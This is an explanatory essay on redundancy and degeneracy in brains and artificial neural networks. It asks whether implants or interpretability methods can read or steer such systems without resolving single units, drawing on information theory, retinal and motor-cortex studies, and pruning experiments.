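# Redundancy in brains and neural networks, and whether they can be read or controlled without resolving single units

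## The argument and the terms it needs

Brains and artificial neural networks both compute with large numbers of small units, and in both, the information the units carry overlaps. Many neurons in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that governs movement, change their firing when an animal reaches to the left. Many elements of a language model respond differently to a happy text and an angry one. This overlap is called redundancy: together, the units provide less information than the sum of what each provides alone. Some engineers of brain implants, and some machine-learning researchers who inspect language models, argue that because such systems spread information over many units, a person can find out what the system is doing, and perhaps change what it does, by working with the population as a whole, without recording, driving or understanding each unit. Whether they are right matters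 a great deal, because a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and today's implants reach at most some thousands.

### Units, activity and the population state

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends out its own. *Mind Causality* estimates that a neuron has perhaps 20,000 inputs and sends a single stream of output to perhaps 20,000 other cells. The output consists of spikes, brief electrical pulses that the neuron emits when its excitation passes a threshold. In setting out the standard view, *Beyond Spikes* (2013) notes that all spikes of one neuron look alike. Whatever they convey must therefore lie in their number and timing. Neuroscientists usually count the spikes in a short window and treat the count as the neuron's activity.

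An artificial unit is a step in a calculation. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve:

r = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights learned in training, b is the constant, and f is a curve such as tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The result, r, is the unit's activation. A layer is a set of units that work in parallel and pass their activations to the next layer. Theorists also use these units to model neurons. In *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) feed the units' outputs back in as inputs, so that the activations change over time as firing rates do.

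If three units, A, B and C, all follow the speed of a hand, then at speed s, A might fire 2s spikes per window, B s and C 3s. At speed 2, the population state is the list of their counts, (4, 2, 6), which is a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis for each unit. The same arithmetic works for a thousand units, with a thousand axes. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) defines the state in the same way for whichever neurons an experimenter has recorded, and describes how the point traces a path during a task.

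As the hand speeds up, the state of the three units moves along a straight line through (2, 1, 3), (4, 2, 6) and (6, 3, 9). Such a line is a direction, a weighted combination of units. One direction covers all the variation here, so the dimensionality is one although there are three axes. The example is also fully redundant, because once A's count is known, B and C add no information about speed. Real recordings are messier, but *Multiregion neuronal activity* reports that across many brain areas and tasks, far fewer dimensions than neurons account for most of the variance in the firing of hundreds of cells.

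### Reading and control

Reading means inferring something from activity, and control means changing activity to get a wanted result. An observer of the three units can read the speed from B alone, from the total divided by six, or from the weighted sum (2A + B + 3C)/14, and all three agree. If each count carried independent noise of equal size, the weighted sum would be the most accurate. The observer need not know why the units behave as they do. In *Coding in Large-Scale Cortical Populations*, MacLean and Hatsopoulos note more generally that a decoder can treat a code's workings and purpose as a black box and establish only what the code represents.

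Suppose the hand is moving at speed 2 and an experimenter who wants speed 3 delivers a pulse that adds two spikes to every unit.

| Situation | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Speed 3, reached naturally | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Speed 2, plus two spikes in each unit | 6 | 4 | 8 | 18 |

The push has moved the three units to (6, 4, 8), a state off the line that they never take on their own. An experimenter who checked only the total would miss this and conclude that the push had worked. The three ways of reading the speed used to agree, but now B gives 4, the total gives 3, and the weighted sum gives about 2.9. The hand's speed depends on how strongly each unit acts on the muscles, which none of these readings has revealed. The hand will move too fast if only B drives the muscles and too slowly if only C does.

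Zhou makes the same point without numbers in *A Full Dive*, an essay on brain-computer interfaces. Because neurons are correlated, a small sample reveals a lot about the rest, much as a viewer can still follow the plot of a low-resolution film. For writing to the brain, Zhou calls the same correlation a "double-edged sword", since the stimulation has to reach the neurons that cause a percept and not those that merely accompany it. The equipment may also allow only one kind of access. The LessWrong post *research direction be the agi you want to see in the world* observes that functional MRI, which tracks brain activity from outside the skull, offers coarse read access and no write access.

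### Three meanings of "resolve"

To resolve a unit is to deal with it separately from the others, and that can mean measuring it, driving it or interpreting it.

An electrode in brain tissue picks up voltage from several neurons at once. Bayones and colleagues describe how researchers filter this signal and mark every event that crosses a threshold, which gives the combined spiking of the neurons near the electrode's tip. Researchers need a further step, called spike sorting, to compare the shapes of the events and assign each one to a presumed single neuron.

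Driving a unit separately means changing its activity without changing that of its neighbours. Current from an electrode rarely does this. *Artificial Retina*, a chapter on the design of future implants, criticises present devices for activating or recording many cells indiscriminately.

Interpreting a unit means knowing what its activity represents or what it contributes to the system's behaviour. In the simplest case, the researcher can describe its tuning, which is how its activity depends on a stimulus, movement or concept. Researchers can measure a unit well and still be unable to interpret it. Bayones and colleagues stress that many neurons in higher cortical areas respond to nonlinear mixtures of several things at once, and that these mixtures change during a single trial.

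Measuring and driving single units is easy in an artificial network, because whoever runs the model can read and overwrite every activation exactly. Doing without single-unit resolution there can therefore only mean doing without an interpretation of each unit. In a brain, measuring, driving and interpreting single cells are each difficult in their own way. Success with a language model whose units nobody understands is therefore no evidence that an implant could work without measuring or driving cells one at a time.

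### Four ways of working coarsely

One option is to sample a few units and ignore the rest. Williamson and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, found that recordings from tens of neurons were enough to identify the dominant patterns of shared variability, but they could check this against a larger population only in simulated networks. Zhou adds that the animals were looking at a blank screen, and that later work by the same group found that the result varied with task complexity.

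Another way to avoid resolving single units is to record the summed activity of many neurons. The sum may cover only the handful of cells near an electrode tip, or far more, as in functional MRI, which averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons (*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, 2024). Quanta Magazine (2021) compares the signal from thousands of neurons to the hush in a restaurant after a waiter drops a glass, which is unmistakable even though nobody can make out the separate conversations. For small sums, *Accurate estimation of neural population dynamics without spike sorting* (Trautmann, Stavisky and colleagues, 2019) uses the mathematical theory of random projections to argue that unsorted threshold crossings preserve the shape of the population's activity.

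Control can likewise act on many units at once, by stimulating them with a pulse of current, light or ultrasound. The operator chooses the strength and timing of the pulse but has little influence over how much of it each cell receives.

The last option is to use a weighted direction, fitting the weights to data without needing to know what any unit means. To read a network, a researcher can use a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts some property of the input or of the network's behaviour. To control the network, the researcher can steer it by adding a direction to its activations while it runs.

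Reading and controlling a weighted sum both require access to every unit that has a weight. A total of 12 spikes is not enough to calculate (2A + B + 3C)/14. Moving the three units from (4, 2, 6) to (6, 3, 9) means adding two spikes to A, one to B and three to C, which requires control of single units. The method is coarse only in how it interprets activity. Implant designers often fit weights to pooled channels instead, but each channel then mixes the activity of its cells before the weights are applied.

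### The argument and its parties

The reasoning that leads from overlap to coarse methods runs as follows.

1. Many units jointly carry what matters, whether that is a movement, a percept or a concept.
2. So a modest number of samples or sums recovers it.
3. So a push shared by many units moves it.
4. So nobody needs to resolve single units.

Few people defend all four lines at once. Designers of brain-computer interfaces, which turn neural activity into commands for a cursor or a robotic arm, mostly rely on the first two. *Real-time, neural signal processing for high-density brain-implantable devices* reports that some of them believe their devices can skip spike sorting. Krishna Shenoy, the senior author of the work by Trautmann and colleagues, said in a Stanford news item republished by Neuroscience News that observing brain activity "turns out to be easier than we initially expected".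 In machine learning, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) focus their analysis in *Representation Engineering* on patterns of activity across whole populations rather than on neurons and circuits, and they claim results for both reading and control.

*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, the write-up of a workshop with 16 researchers and specialists, contrasts bottom-up and top-down approaches to the brain in a way that bears on the dispute. A bottom-up approach starts from the lowest functional level of the nervous system, such as the synapse, and scales up to an entire brain, with projects to map the brain's wiring as the main example. A top-down approach measures the function of the whole brain at limited resolution, as functional MRI does at about a millimetre and a second. The write-up favours top-down methods because they give useful results along the way, such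 as reconstructions of what a person sees, while the bottom-up approach might not reach a whole human brain in time to matter for AI.

That reasoning rests on what hardware can do, not on redundancy. In a comment on the write-up, Sumner Norman, who designs brain-computer interfaces, cited an estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles about every 7.4 years. He predicted that a whole human brain could be recorded in 2104, but his own figures imply a later date, since going from 10,000 neurons to 10¹¹ takes about 23 doublings, or some 170 years. He also cited the "butcher number", the number of neurons a probe destroys for each one it records, as about 200 for the Utah array (a grid of stiff needles) and 2.5 for the thinner Neuropixels probe. Norman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On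 Fusing Humans*, is working on ultrasound that would cover most of the brain at a resolution of about 100 microns. All this is a reason to want premise 2 to be true, but it isn't evidence that it is.

"Top-down" also means different things in the two fields. At the workshop it described coarse measurement, whereas Zou and colleagues use it for their own method, which has access to every activation at full precision but doesn't interpret individual units.

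Retinal implant researchers dispute that neural activity can be controlled well without resolving single cells. The eye's output cells come in different types that lie intermixed, and *Artificial Retina* attributes the partial results of present devices to indiscriminate stimulation. Circuit-level interpretability researchers dispute that a network can be understood without resolving its units. Zou and colleagues describe this rival school as seeking to reverse-engineer a network completely, down to the connections between individual neurons or features. One practical reason for leaving spikes unsorted is also weakening, because *Live Spike Sorting of Large-scale Neural Recordings* (Muralidharan, Leng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts the spikes of hundreds of neurons within milliseconds, during the recording.

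### Where the steps could fail

The conclusion (line 4) means something different for each method. Someone who records summed activity gives up measuring single units, someone who stimulates a patch of tissue gives up driving them individually, and someone who uses a linear probe gives up only interpreting them. Evidence that one of these steps can be skipped does not show that the others can be, without further argument. Some theorists make a stronger claim about interpretation. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* distinguishes a weak view, on which paths through the population's state space are useful summaries of many interacting parts, from a strong view, on which they are complete explanations and leave little or no need to identify the parts. An engineer can use population methods while holding only the weak view.

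Line 3 depends on a causal premise that line 1 does not contain. In the three-unit example, the pulse failed even though every unit carried the speed perfectly.

Whether line 2 holds depends largely on what "recovers" means. Dinc and colleagues argue from theory that thousands of recorded neurons may be enough to decode what a population represents at one instant, but that predicting its activity over the following seconds may require access to millions. In *Inferring low-dimensional network dynamics with variational latent Gaussian process*, Zhao and Park (2016) state the inference as a conditional, saying that a "sufficient amount of redundancy" would give access to the computation from a small subset of neurons.

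Many units can be involved without sufficient redundancy among them. Suppose that speed were the difference between two counts, A − B, and that both counts also rose and fell together for unrelated reasons. The pair would carry the speed exactly, but neither unit alone would reveal much about it, and their sum might reveal nothing. This is synergy, the opposite of redundancy, and it also satisfies line 1. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) gives a related warning about real data. Researchers have found signals that are barely perceptible in any one neuron but clear in the combined population, which doesn't prove that the neurons act in concert. The neurons could each respond in their own way without consistently varying together, and then a few of them would be a poor guide to the rest.

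## Kinds of redundancy and how they are measured

Neuroscientists and engineers use the word "redundancy" for at least four arrangements: copies of one unit, different units that vary together, two structures that do the same job by different means, and many population states that lead to the same output. Premise 2 of the argument, that a modest number of samples or sums recovers what matters, is nearly true by definition for copies but can be false for the other arrangements.

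### Where the ideas came from

In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes, removed parts of their cortex and tested them again. He reported in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929) that the loss in performance depended mostly on how much cortex he had removed and hardly on where. Lashley concluded that, for such tasks, parts of the cortex could substitute for one another. Critics, among them Walter Hunter, replied that a rat can navigate a maze by sight, touch or smell, so a rat that loses the cortex for one sense can use another. If they were right, the surviving tissue supported the task in a different way rather than duplicating what was lost.

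The mathematician John von Neumann's 1956 paper on building reliable machines from unreliable parts starts with a simple scheme in which three copies of a machine do the same calculation and a majority vote decides the result. If each copy errs once in 100 runs, independently of the others, the probability that at least two err in the same run is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. Since the voting device can fail too, von Neumann then replaced every wire with a bundle of wires and counted the bundle as "on" when nearly all its wires were on. Anyone reading such a bundle needs only the fraction of active wires. No arrangement suits coarse reading better, but it works because the designer made sure that all the wires carry the same message and fail independently, and we can't assume either about a brain.

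Horace Barlow, a British physiologist, argued in 1961 that the senses remove redundancy. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to have similar brightness, so cells that each signalled the brightness of one point would largely repeat each other. A code that signalled only differences would need fewer spikes. If a brain removed redundancy perfectly, the activity of a small sample of neurons would be of little use for predicting the rest. In 2001 Barlow conceded that he had put too much weight on economy, since redundancy in its input lets a brain learn which things go together.

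In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished redundancy, in which identical elements perform the same function, from degeneracy, in which different structures produce the same result. For example, several different three-letter DNA sequences can specify the same amino acid, which is degeneracy. On Hunter's reading, Lashley's rats also showed degeneracy.

### Copies, shared directions and many-to-one maps

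Units can vary together without being copies of each other. Units A, B and C in the earlier example fire at different rates, but a single direction describes them all. A fourth unit that slowed down as the others sped up would fit on the same direction with a negative weight. Training can move a population towards this arrangement. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that dimensionality fell as two macaques learned to combine a colour with a shape to predict a reward. The experimenters recorded 376 neurons in total by moving their electrodes between sessions, so the finding describes the neurons' typical responses and cannot show how all of them fluctuate together on a single trial.

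Degeneracy, in which different structures perform the same function, is much less useful to an observer, because knowing how to read one structure may not help with another. For example, a pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time, but knowing how to tell the time from a pendulum's swing doesn't help someone read the mechanism inside the watch.

Many-to-one maps arise wherever a large population drives a small one. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, Hennig, Golub and colleagues describe how millions of neurons in the brain's motor areas act through tens of thousands in the spinal cord on about thirty muscles of the arm and hand, so many population states must produce the same movement. Suppose the summed activity of two units sets a cursor's speed. The states (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) all give a speed of 6. Moving the state along the direction (1, 1) changes the speed, so that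 direction is called output-potent. Moving it along (1, −1) does not change the speed, so that direction is called output-null. When Hennig and colleagues had monkeys steer a cursor with about 90 recorded units, they used only the ten directions with the largest shared activity, of which two were output-potent and eight output-null.

Here the redundancy is between states that produce the same output, and the units themselves may share no information. The two cursor units could vary independently, and many combinations of their activity would still make 6. An observer who knows only the speed cannot work out which combination produced it. Hennig and colleagues cite evidence that animals may prepare a movement without executing it by keeping the preparatory activity in output-null directions, where an observer measuring only the output would miss it.

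### Measuring overlap in bits

Information theory provides a common scale. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a monkey is about to reach for one of eight equally likely targets, an observer faces three bits of uncertainty, because three well-chosen questions will single out the target. The general formula for the uncertainty about a quantity S, called its entropy, is

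H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of each value. The mutual information between S and some activity X is the average amount by which knowing X reduces that uncertainty:

I(S; X) = H(S) − H(S | X)

Suppose a hand moves left or right with equal probability, and a unit fires on 90% of leftward movements and 10% of rightward ones. Observing this unit provides 0.53 bits of information about the direction. A perfectly reliable unit would provide 1 bit, and a unit that fired equally often for both directions would provide none.

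The redundancy of two units is the sum of their separate informations minus their joint information:

R = I(S; X₁) + I(S; X₂) − I(S; X₁, X₂)

A positive R means redundancy and a negative R means synergy. For larger groups, the sum runs over all the units. Two of the 90% units with independent errors provide 0.53 bits each but only 0.74 bits together, so R is 0.32 bits. Despite this overlap, the second unit raises the observer's information from 0.53 to 0.74 bits, because when both units agree they are rarely both wrong.

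### What a total can and cannot reveal

A more redundant group of units is not always safer to add up, even when the group is only a pair.

Let s be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let two units have activities x₁ = s and x₂ = 1 − s. Two neighbouring neurons that prefer opposite directions of movement behave roughly like this. Either unit alone determines s, so each carries 1 bit about s. Together they also carry 1 bit, so the redundancy is 1 bit and the pair is fully redundant. But x₁ + x₂ is always 1, so an electrode that recorded only this sum would provide no information about s.

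Now let x₁ and x₂ be independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and let s be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Neither unit alone gives any information about s, but the two together determine it, so R is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 bit, which is pure synergy. The total is 1 when the units differ and 0 or 2 when they match, so it also determines s. However, no single cut-off on the total can recover s, because 0 and 2 must be treated alike.

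Synergy doesn't guarantee a useful total either. Suppose two units each take the value 0, 1 or 2, but never the same value at once, and the six possible states are equally likely. Let s be 0 for the states (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0), and 1 for their mirror images (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2). The two units together determine s, although neither alone carries any information about it. The total doesn't carry any either, because the three states for each value of s have the same totals of 1, 3 and 2.

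| Pair | x₁ alone (bits) | x₂ alone (bits) | Both (bits) | R (bits) | Total only (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, x₁ = x₂ = s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposed pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or pair | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Mirror-image pair | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Redundancy is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for reading a pooled signal. A total measures the population state only along the direction that weights every unit equally. The opposed pair moves between (1, 0) and (0, 1), at right angles to that direction, so its signal lies entirely in what would be an output-null direction for the electrode. An observer who samples units separately can read the signal from either member of the pair.

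R is also a net figure, in which synergy can cancel overlap, so a population with R near zero may still contain substantial overlap. Suppose two units both carry the same bit exactly, and each also holds one of two coin tosses that determine a second bit by exclusive-or. Each unit alone provides 1 bit and the pair provides 2, so R is zero, although the units overlap completely on the first bit and are synergistic on the second.

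### Why adding up copies helps

Summing does pay when units respond in the same direction and their noise is independent. Take N units whose noise has the same variance, σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the noise of any two of them. The variance of a sum equals the variances of all its terms plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρσ², so

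Var(x₁ + … + x_N) = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ² [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If the noise is independent across units, ρ is zero, and the total has variance Nσ² and standard deviation σ√N. Suppose each unit fires one extra spike when the hand speeds up, against noise with a standard deviation of 5 spikes. The change in one unit is a fifth of its noise, so an observer would hardly notice it. The total of 100 such units rises by 100 spikes against noise of 50, so the change is twice the noise.

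Here ρ describes only the fluctuations that remain when the hand does the same thing each time, so two units can respond to speed identically and still have a ρ of zero. Shared noise would make ρ positive and reduce the benefit of summing the units. Units with opposite preferences would also reduce the benefit. If half of the 100 units fired one spike fewer while the other half fired one more, the total would not change, but the noise would still be 50.

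### Redundancy in the retina

In the retina, researchers can record a large share of the output neurons, called ganglion cells, in one patch of tissue. Marre, Botella-Soler and colleagues (2018), in *High accuracy decoding of dynamical motion from a large retinal population*, did this in salamanders and guinea pigs with 252 electrodes while a dark bar moved at random across the patch. To estimate the bar's position, they gave each cell its own filter, a curve lasting up to half a second on either side of a spike, and added that curve to the estimate whenever the cell fired. They fitted the filters on two thirds of the recording and tested them on the remaining third. The estimate correlated with the true path at about 0.95 for 140 guinea-pig cells and 0.9 in the salamander.

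Marre and colleagues report a 6.4-fold redundancy for 123 salamander cells and 6.6-fold for 140 guinea-pig cells. These figures must be the summed information from individual cells divided by the information from all the cells together. The preprint defines redundancy as the inverse of that ratio, and the journal version, *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population*, defines it as one minus the inverse, but both quantities are below 1 in a redundant population. A 6.4-fold redundancy means that about 84% of the salamander cells' summed information was overlap.

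The ratio depends on how many cells are included. Groups of fewer than ten cells were nearly independent, and redundancy grew as Marre and colleagues added cells from the same small patch. The ratio also covers only the information about the bar's position that their linear decoder could extract.

Marre and colleagues found six groups of salamander retinal cells, with no cell in common, that could each track the bar with a correlation of 0.85, so recording a sample of the cells can be enough. But a simpler method failed despite this redundancy. They had expected a hill of activity to travel across the retina with the bar, but when they took the peak of the firing map as the bar's position, the correlation was 0.06. Correcting for uneven coverage and the cells' delays raised it only to 0.25. The cells were silent 89% of the time on average, and many responded when the bar was well outside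 the area to which they were thought to be sensitive. The successful decoder needed each cell's spikes separately and filters fitted to recordings of the moving bar.

*Error-Robust Modes of the Retinal Population Code* describes a form of redundancy in about 150 salamander cells that is closer to von Neumann's bundles. Its model sorts the cells' many spike patterns into a modest number of collective modes. When the experimenters repeated a stimulus, the same mode recurred far more reliably than the same exact pattern. An observer can therefore identify the mode despite some mistakes about individual cells, although the researchers had to record the cells separately to find the modes.

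### Redundancy in the motor cortex, and how learning changes it

Brain-computer interfaces mostly read the motor cortex, so its redundancy matters more directly to the argument. *Redundant information encoding in primary motor cortex* (So, Ganguly and colleagues, 2012) measured it in two macaques that moved a cursor to targets, first with an arm and then through an interface driven by their neurons. During arm movements, neurons on the side of the brain opposite the arm carried more information about the target than neurons on the same side, and more of it was redundant. When the monkeys used the interface, the neurons that drove it were the most informative and the most redundant. The researchers then retrained the interface to use the other hemisphere, which had been less redundant during arm movements, and its neurons became the most informative and the most redundant.

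*Transitioning from global to local computational strategies during brain-machine interface learning* found a similar split. As the animal improved, redundancy rose among the neurons that drove the interface and fell among the others.

Part of this could result from how R is calculated. With eight equally likely targets, no group of neurons can provide more than three bits about the target. If every neuron becomes more informative, the sum of their individual information keeps growing while their joint information cannot exceed three bits, so R rises. The motor-cortex results show that informative neurons overlap, but not that the brain arranges the overlap for its own sake.

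In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) trained two macaques to tell apart two orientations in a noisy image, with two such tasks for each animal. Over weeks of training, they recorded from V4, a mid-level visual area, and calculated the linear Fisher information in the responses, which is how precisely the best weighted sum of the responses can detect a small change in the stimulus. They repeated the calculation after shuffling the trials so that each unit kept its own responses but the units no longer fluctuated together. They measured redundancy as the difference between the shuffled and real values.

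Liu and colleagues report that redundancy was close to zero at the start of training, but by the end roughly half of each neuron's information was shared with other recorded neurons. They expressed this overlap as a percentage of each neuron's information, so the rise cannot simply reflect neurons becoming more informative. After training, the information also levelled off at smaller group sizes, so a small sample captured a larger share of the recorded population's information, as premise 2 requires. In a simulation with 256 neurons, learning lowered the information in the whole population but raised it in small subsets, and the smallest subsets gained the most.

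Liu and colleagues contrast this result with the classic view, dating back to Barlow, that learning should make a sensory code less redundant. They believe the brain feeds its expectations about the task back to the visual neurons, so that each neuron comes to carry some of the same information as the others. The evidence comes from two monkeys and from groups of 17 to 55 units, and in one of the four training periods the information in the real responses did not track learning. When the same monkeys viewed the images at the end of a session without doing the task, the same neurons showed no consistent rise in redundancy. Redundancy measured during passive viewing may therefore be a poor guide to the redundancy of the same neurons during a task.

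The shuffled measure counts only overlap that comes from joint fluctuations. In the left-or-right example, two copies with independent noise have an R of 0.32 bits, but they would score zero on this measure because shuffling does not change them. Many neurons could therefore have carried the same message before training, even though the score was near zero. For the same reason, the retina's 6.4 is not comparable with the one half in V4. The average noise correlation between pairs of neurons, which many laboratories report, did not change systematically during training. Only correlations that resemble the effect of the stimulus itself limit the information, and an average over all pairs can hide them.

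### What raises or lowers degeneracy in trained networks

Degeneracy has to be measured differently because it concerns whole solutions, not the overlap between units. In artificial networks, a researcher can do this by training the same network many times from different random starting weights and comparing the results. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Huang, Singh and colleagues did this with 3,400 recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. They trained the networks on four tasks: remembering the last signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing waves of a given frequency, and tracking position from speed and direction.

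All the networks for a task reached about the same error in training. Huang and colleagues then measured how much the networks differed at three levels. For behaviour, they compared errors on trials or delays longer than those in training. For dynamics, they compared how the population state moved over time. For weights, they compared the connections between units after matching the units of one network as closely as possible to those of another.

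| When this increases | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | fall | rise | fall |
| Feature learning | fall | rise | rise |
| Number of units | fall | fall | fall |
| Pressure towards simpler connections | fall | fall | fall |

Feature learning means that training changes the network's internal responses, whereas a "lazy" network relies on the random ones it started with. A penalty encouraged simpler connections by pushing weights to zero or restricting them to a few dominant patterns.

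The results on harder tasks most favour working at the population level. As tasks got harder, the connections differed more from one network to another, but the population states changed over time in more similar ways. A description of the states would therefore carry over between networks better than a description of the wiring. The effect of size, however, depends on holding the strength of feature learning constant, as Huang and colleagues did when they enlarged the networks. In ordinary training, feature learning tends to weaken as networks grow, which can make their dynamics differ more. The networks were also small, with 128 units in the main experiments and at most 512 in the detailed test of size.

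Networks that perform similarly can also differ in ways that matter to a decoder. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports structurally distinct solutions to one rhythm-generating task, and cites earlier work in which networks given the same working-memory task stored the item either in the rate of activity or in its timing relative to an oscillation. A decoder that averaged activity over time would probably read the rate code and miss the timing code. The rhythms also differed in how widely they were spread over units. The slow theta rhythm involved units of many speeds, while the faster beta and gamma rhythms depended on a concentrated group of fast units.

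Repeated training also does not reveal every workable solution. The method in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalises each new network when a weighted sum of its predecessors' activity can predict its own. The resulting networks still perform the tasks, but they hold information in changing patterns of activity, whereas ordinary networks settle into stable states. They also encode the task's variables less linearly. Some performed better than ordinary networks under difficult conditions that were not included in training.

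## How many units an artificial network can lose

Premise 1 of the argument, that many units jointly carry what matters, is easier to test in an artificial network than in a brain, because a researcher can silence any set of units exactly. Many networks keep working after losing a large share of their units, but only some of the possible reasons for this support the argument.

### Ablation, pruning and random subsets

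Ablation tests whether a network depends on a given part. Researchers silence that part, usually by setting its activations to zero, and measure how the output changes. Pruning permanently deletes units or single weights, usually so that the model needs less memory and computation. Researchers prune the parts that seem to matter least, so success shows only that the network can work with a carefully chosen subset of its units or weights. A surgeon placing an electrode in a brain has much less choice about which neurons lie near it. Random subsampling, which keeps units chosen by chance, is therefore a better model of an implant.

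The result also depends on whether the researcher adjusts the remaining weights after removing units. Suppose a network's output is the sum of ten identical units. Silencing five halves the output, and the network may fail even though each remaining unit still carries all the information. Doubling the remaining weights would restore the original output. Leaving the weights alone therefore tests whether the network still works, while fitting new ones tests whether the remaining units still carry the information.

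### Random subsets of a layer

The basic evidence dates from 2019 to 2023 and comes from image classifiers, which are far smaller than today's language models. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers with a wide last layer, then kept a random group of that layer's units and set the rest to zero, without changing any weights. They drew 500 random groups of each size.

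One network with 512 units in its last layer sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. About 100 of those units were enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. About 200 of 1,024 units were enough for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and about 50 of 512 were enough to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones.

Above these sizes, the excess of the error on new images over its floor was proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of units kept, so a group four times as large had half the excess error. Averaging reduces independent noise at the same rate. Doimo and colleagues also reconstructed the whole layer from weighted sums of the units in a random group, and the small errors that remained were almost uncorrelated between units. They concluded that a wide layer splits into "clones", groups of units that carry the same information and differ only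 by independent noise. These clones resemble the wires in von Neumann's bundles, except that each copy is a group of units instead of a single wire.

Clones formed only when training continued until the network made no errors on its training images, and only with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, even a last layer of 8,192 units contained no clones. That network got about 8% of its training images wrong, and half of the layer was not enough to reconstruct the rest. A layer seems to duplicate its contents only when it has more capacity than the task needs. The clones are weak evidence about language models, which can't predict every next word of their training text because a text rarely determines its next word.

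In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took networks trained on ImageNet, picked random units from the layer before the output, and trained a linear probe to do a different task from those units alone. With 20% of the 2,048 units in that layer of ResNet50, the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of a full-layer probe's. The table gives the share of units they could discard while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

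| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| ViT-S16 | 384 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

A tenth of ResNet50's units were enough to recognise breeds of cats and dogs, but recognising species of flowers took four fifths. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more units.

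Doimo and colleagues found no clones in the same type of network trained on the same images. This is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' result for two reasons. How much of a layer is spare depends on what the observer wants to know, and telling a cat from a truck takes only some of the information needed to distinguish ImageNet's thousand classes. Nanda and colleagues also fitted new weights to every subset of units.

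Nanda and colleagues also replaced the random units with random projections, each a random weighted sum over the whole layer. Probes trained on these sums did significantly worse than probes trained on the same number of single units. Under Premise 2, recovery should work from "samples or sums", but samples worked clearly better in this test.

### Copies and idle units

A network might tolerate the loss of a unit because other units duplicate it, or because the unit did nothing useful. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) measured the two separately. They call a unit prunable if removing it barely changes the network's output, and redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of other units' activities.

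Removing a redundant unit can still damage a network's output. Suppose units A and B always have the same activity, a, and the next layer gives them weights of 100.5 and −99.5. Together they contribute 100.5a − 99.5a = a. Removing B changes the contribution to 100.5a, which would probably ruin the output even though A is a perfect copy of B. Conversely, the network can lose a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, even if no other unit behaves like it.

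Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard. To measure prunability, they silenced random units until a fifth of the network's answers had changed. To measure redundancy, they counted how many directions accounted for 95% of the variation in each layer. In most cases, doubling the width more than doubled the number of both prunable and redundant units. The exceptions were redundant units in the Inception-v3 architecture and prunable units in the ResNet56 architecture when it learned randomly assigned labels.

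Depending on the scale of the random weights at the start of training, wider networks added either more prunable units or more redundant ones. A network's survival after ablation is therefore poor evidence that its units share information. The random subsets are better evidence, because Nanda and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy from each random subset of a given size. If a few important units had held the information, some subsets would have missed them and been much less accurate.

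### Redundancy that deletion does not expose

Weights can be redundant as a set even when no single weight is. For example, a network might output (w₁ + w₂)x for an input x, with w₁ trained to 5 and w₂ to 1, so that the output is 6x. Only the sum of the weights matters, as with the two units that set a cursor's speed in the earlier example, so the network has one more weight than the task needs. But deleting w₁ leaves an output of x, and deleting w₂ leaves 5x, so someone who deleted each weight in turn would conclude that the network needs both.

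*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure of this hidden freedom called the behavioral recovery rank. It counts directions, but a direction here is a weighted combination of the network's parameters (its weights and constants), not its units. The calculation has four steps.

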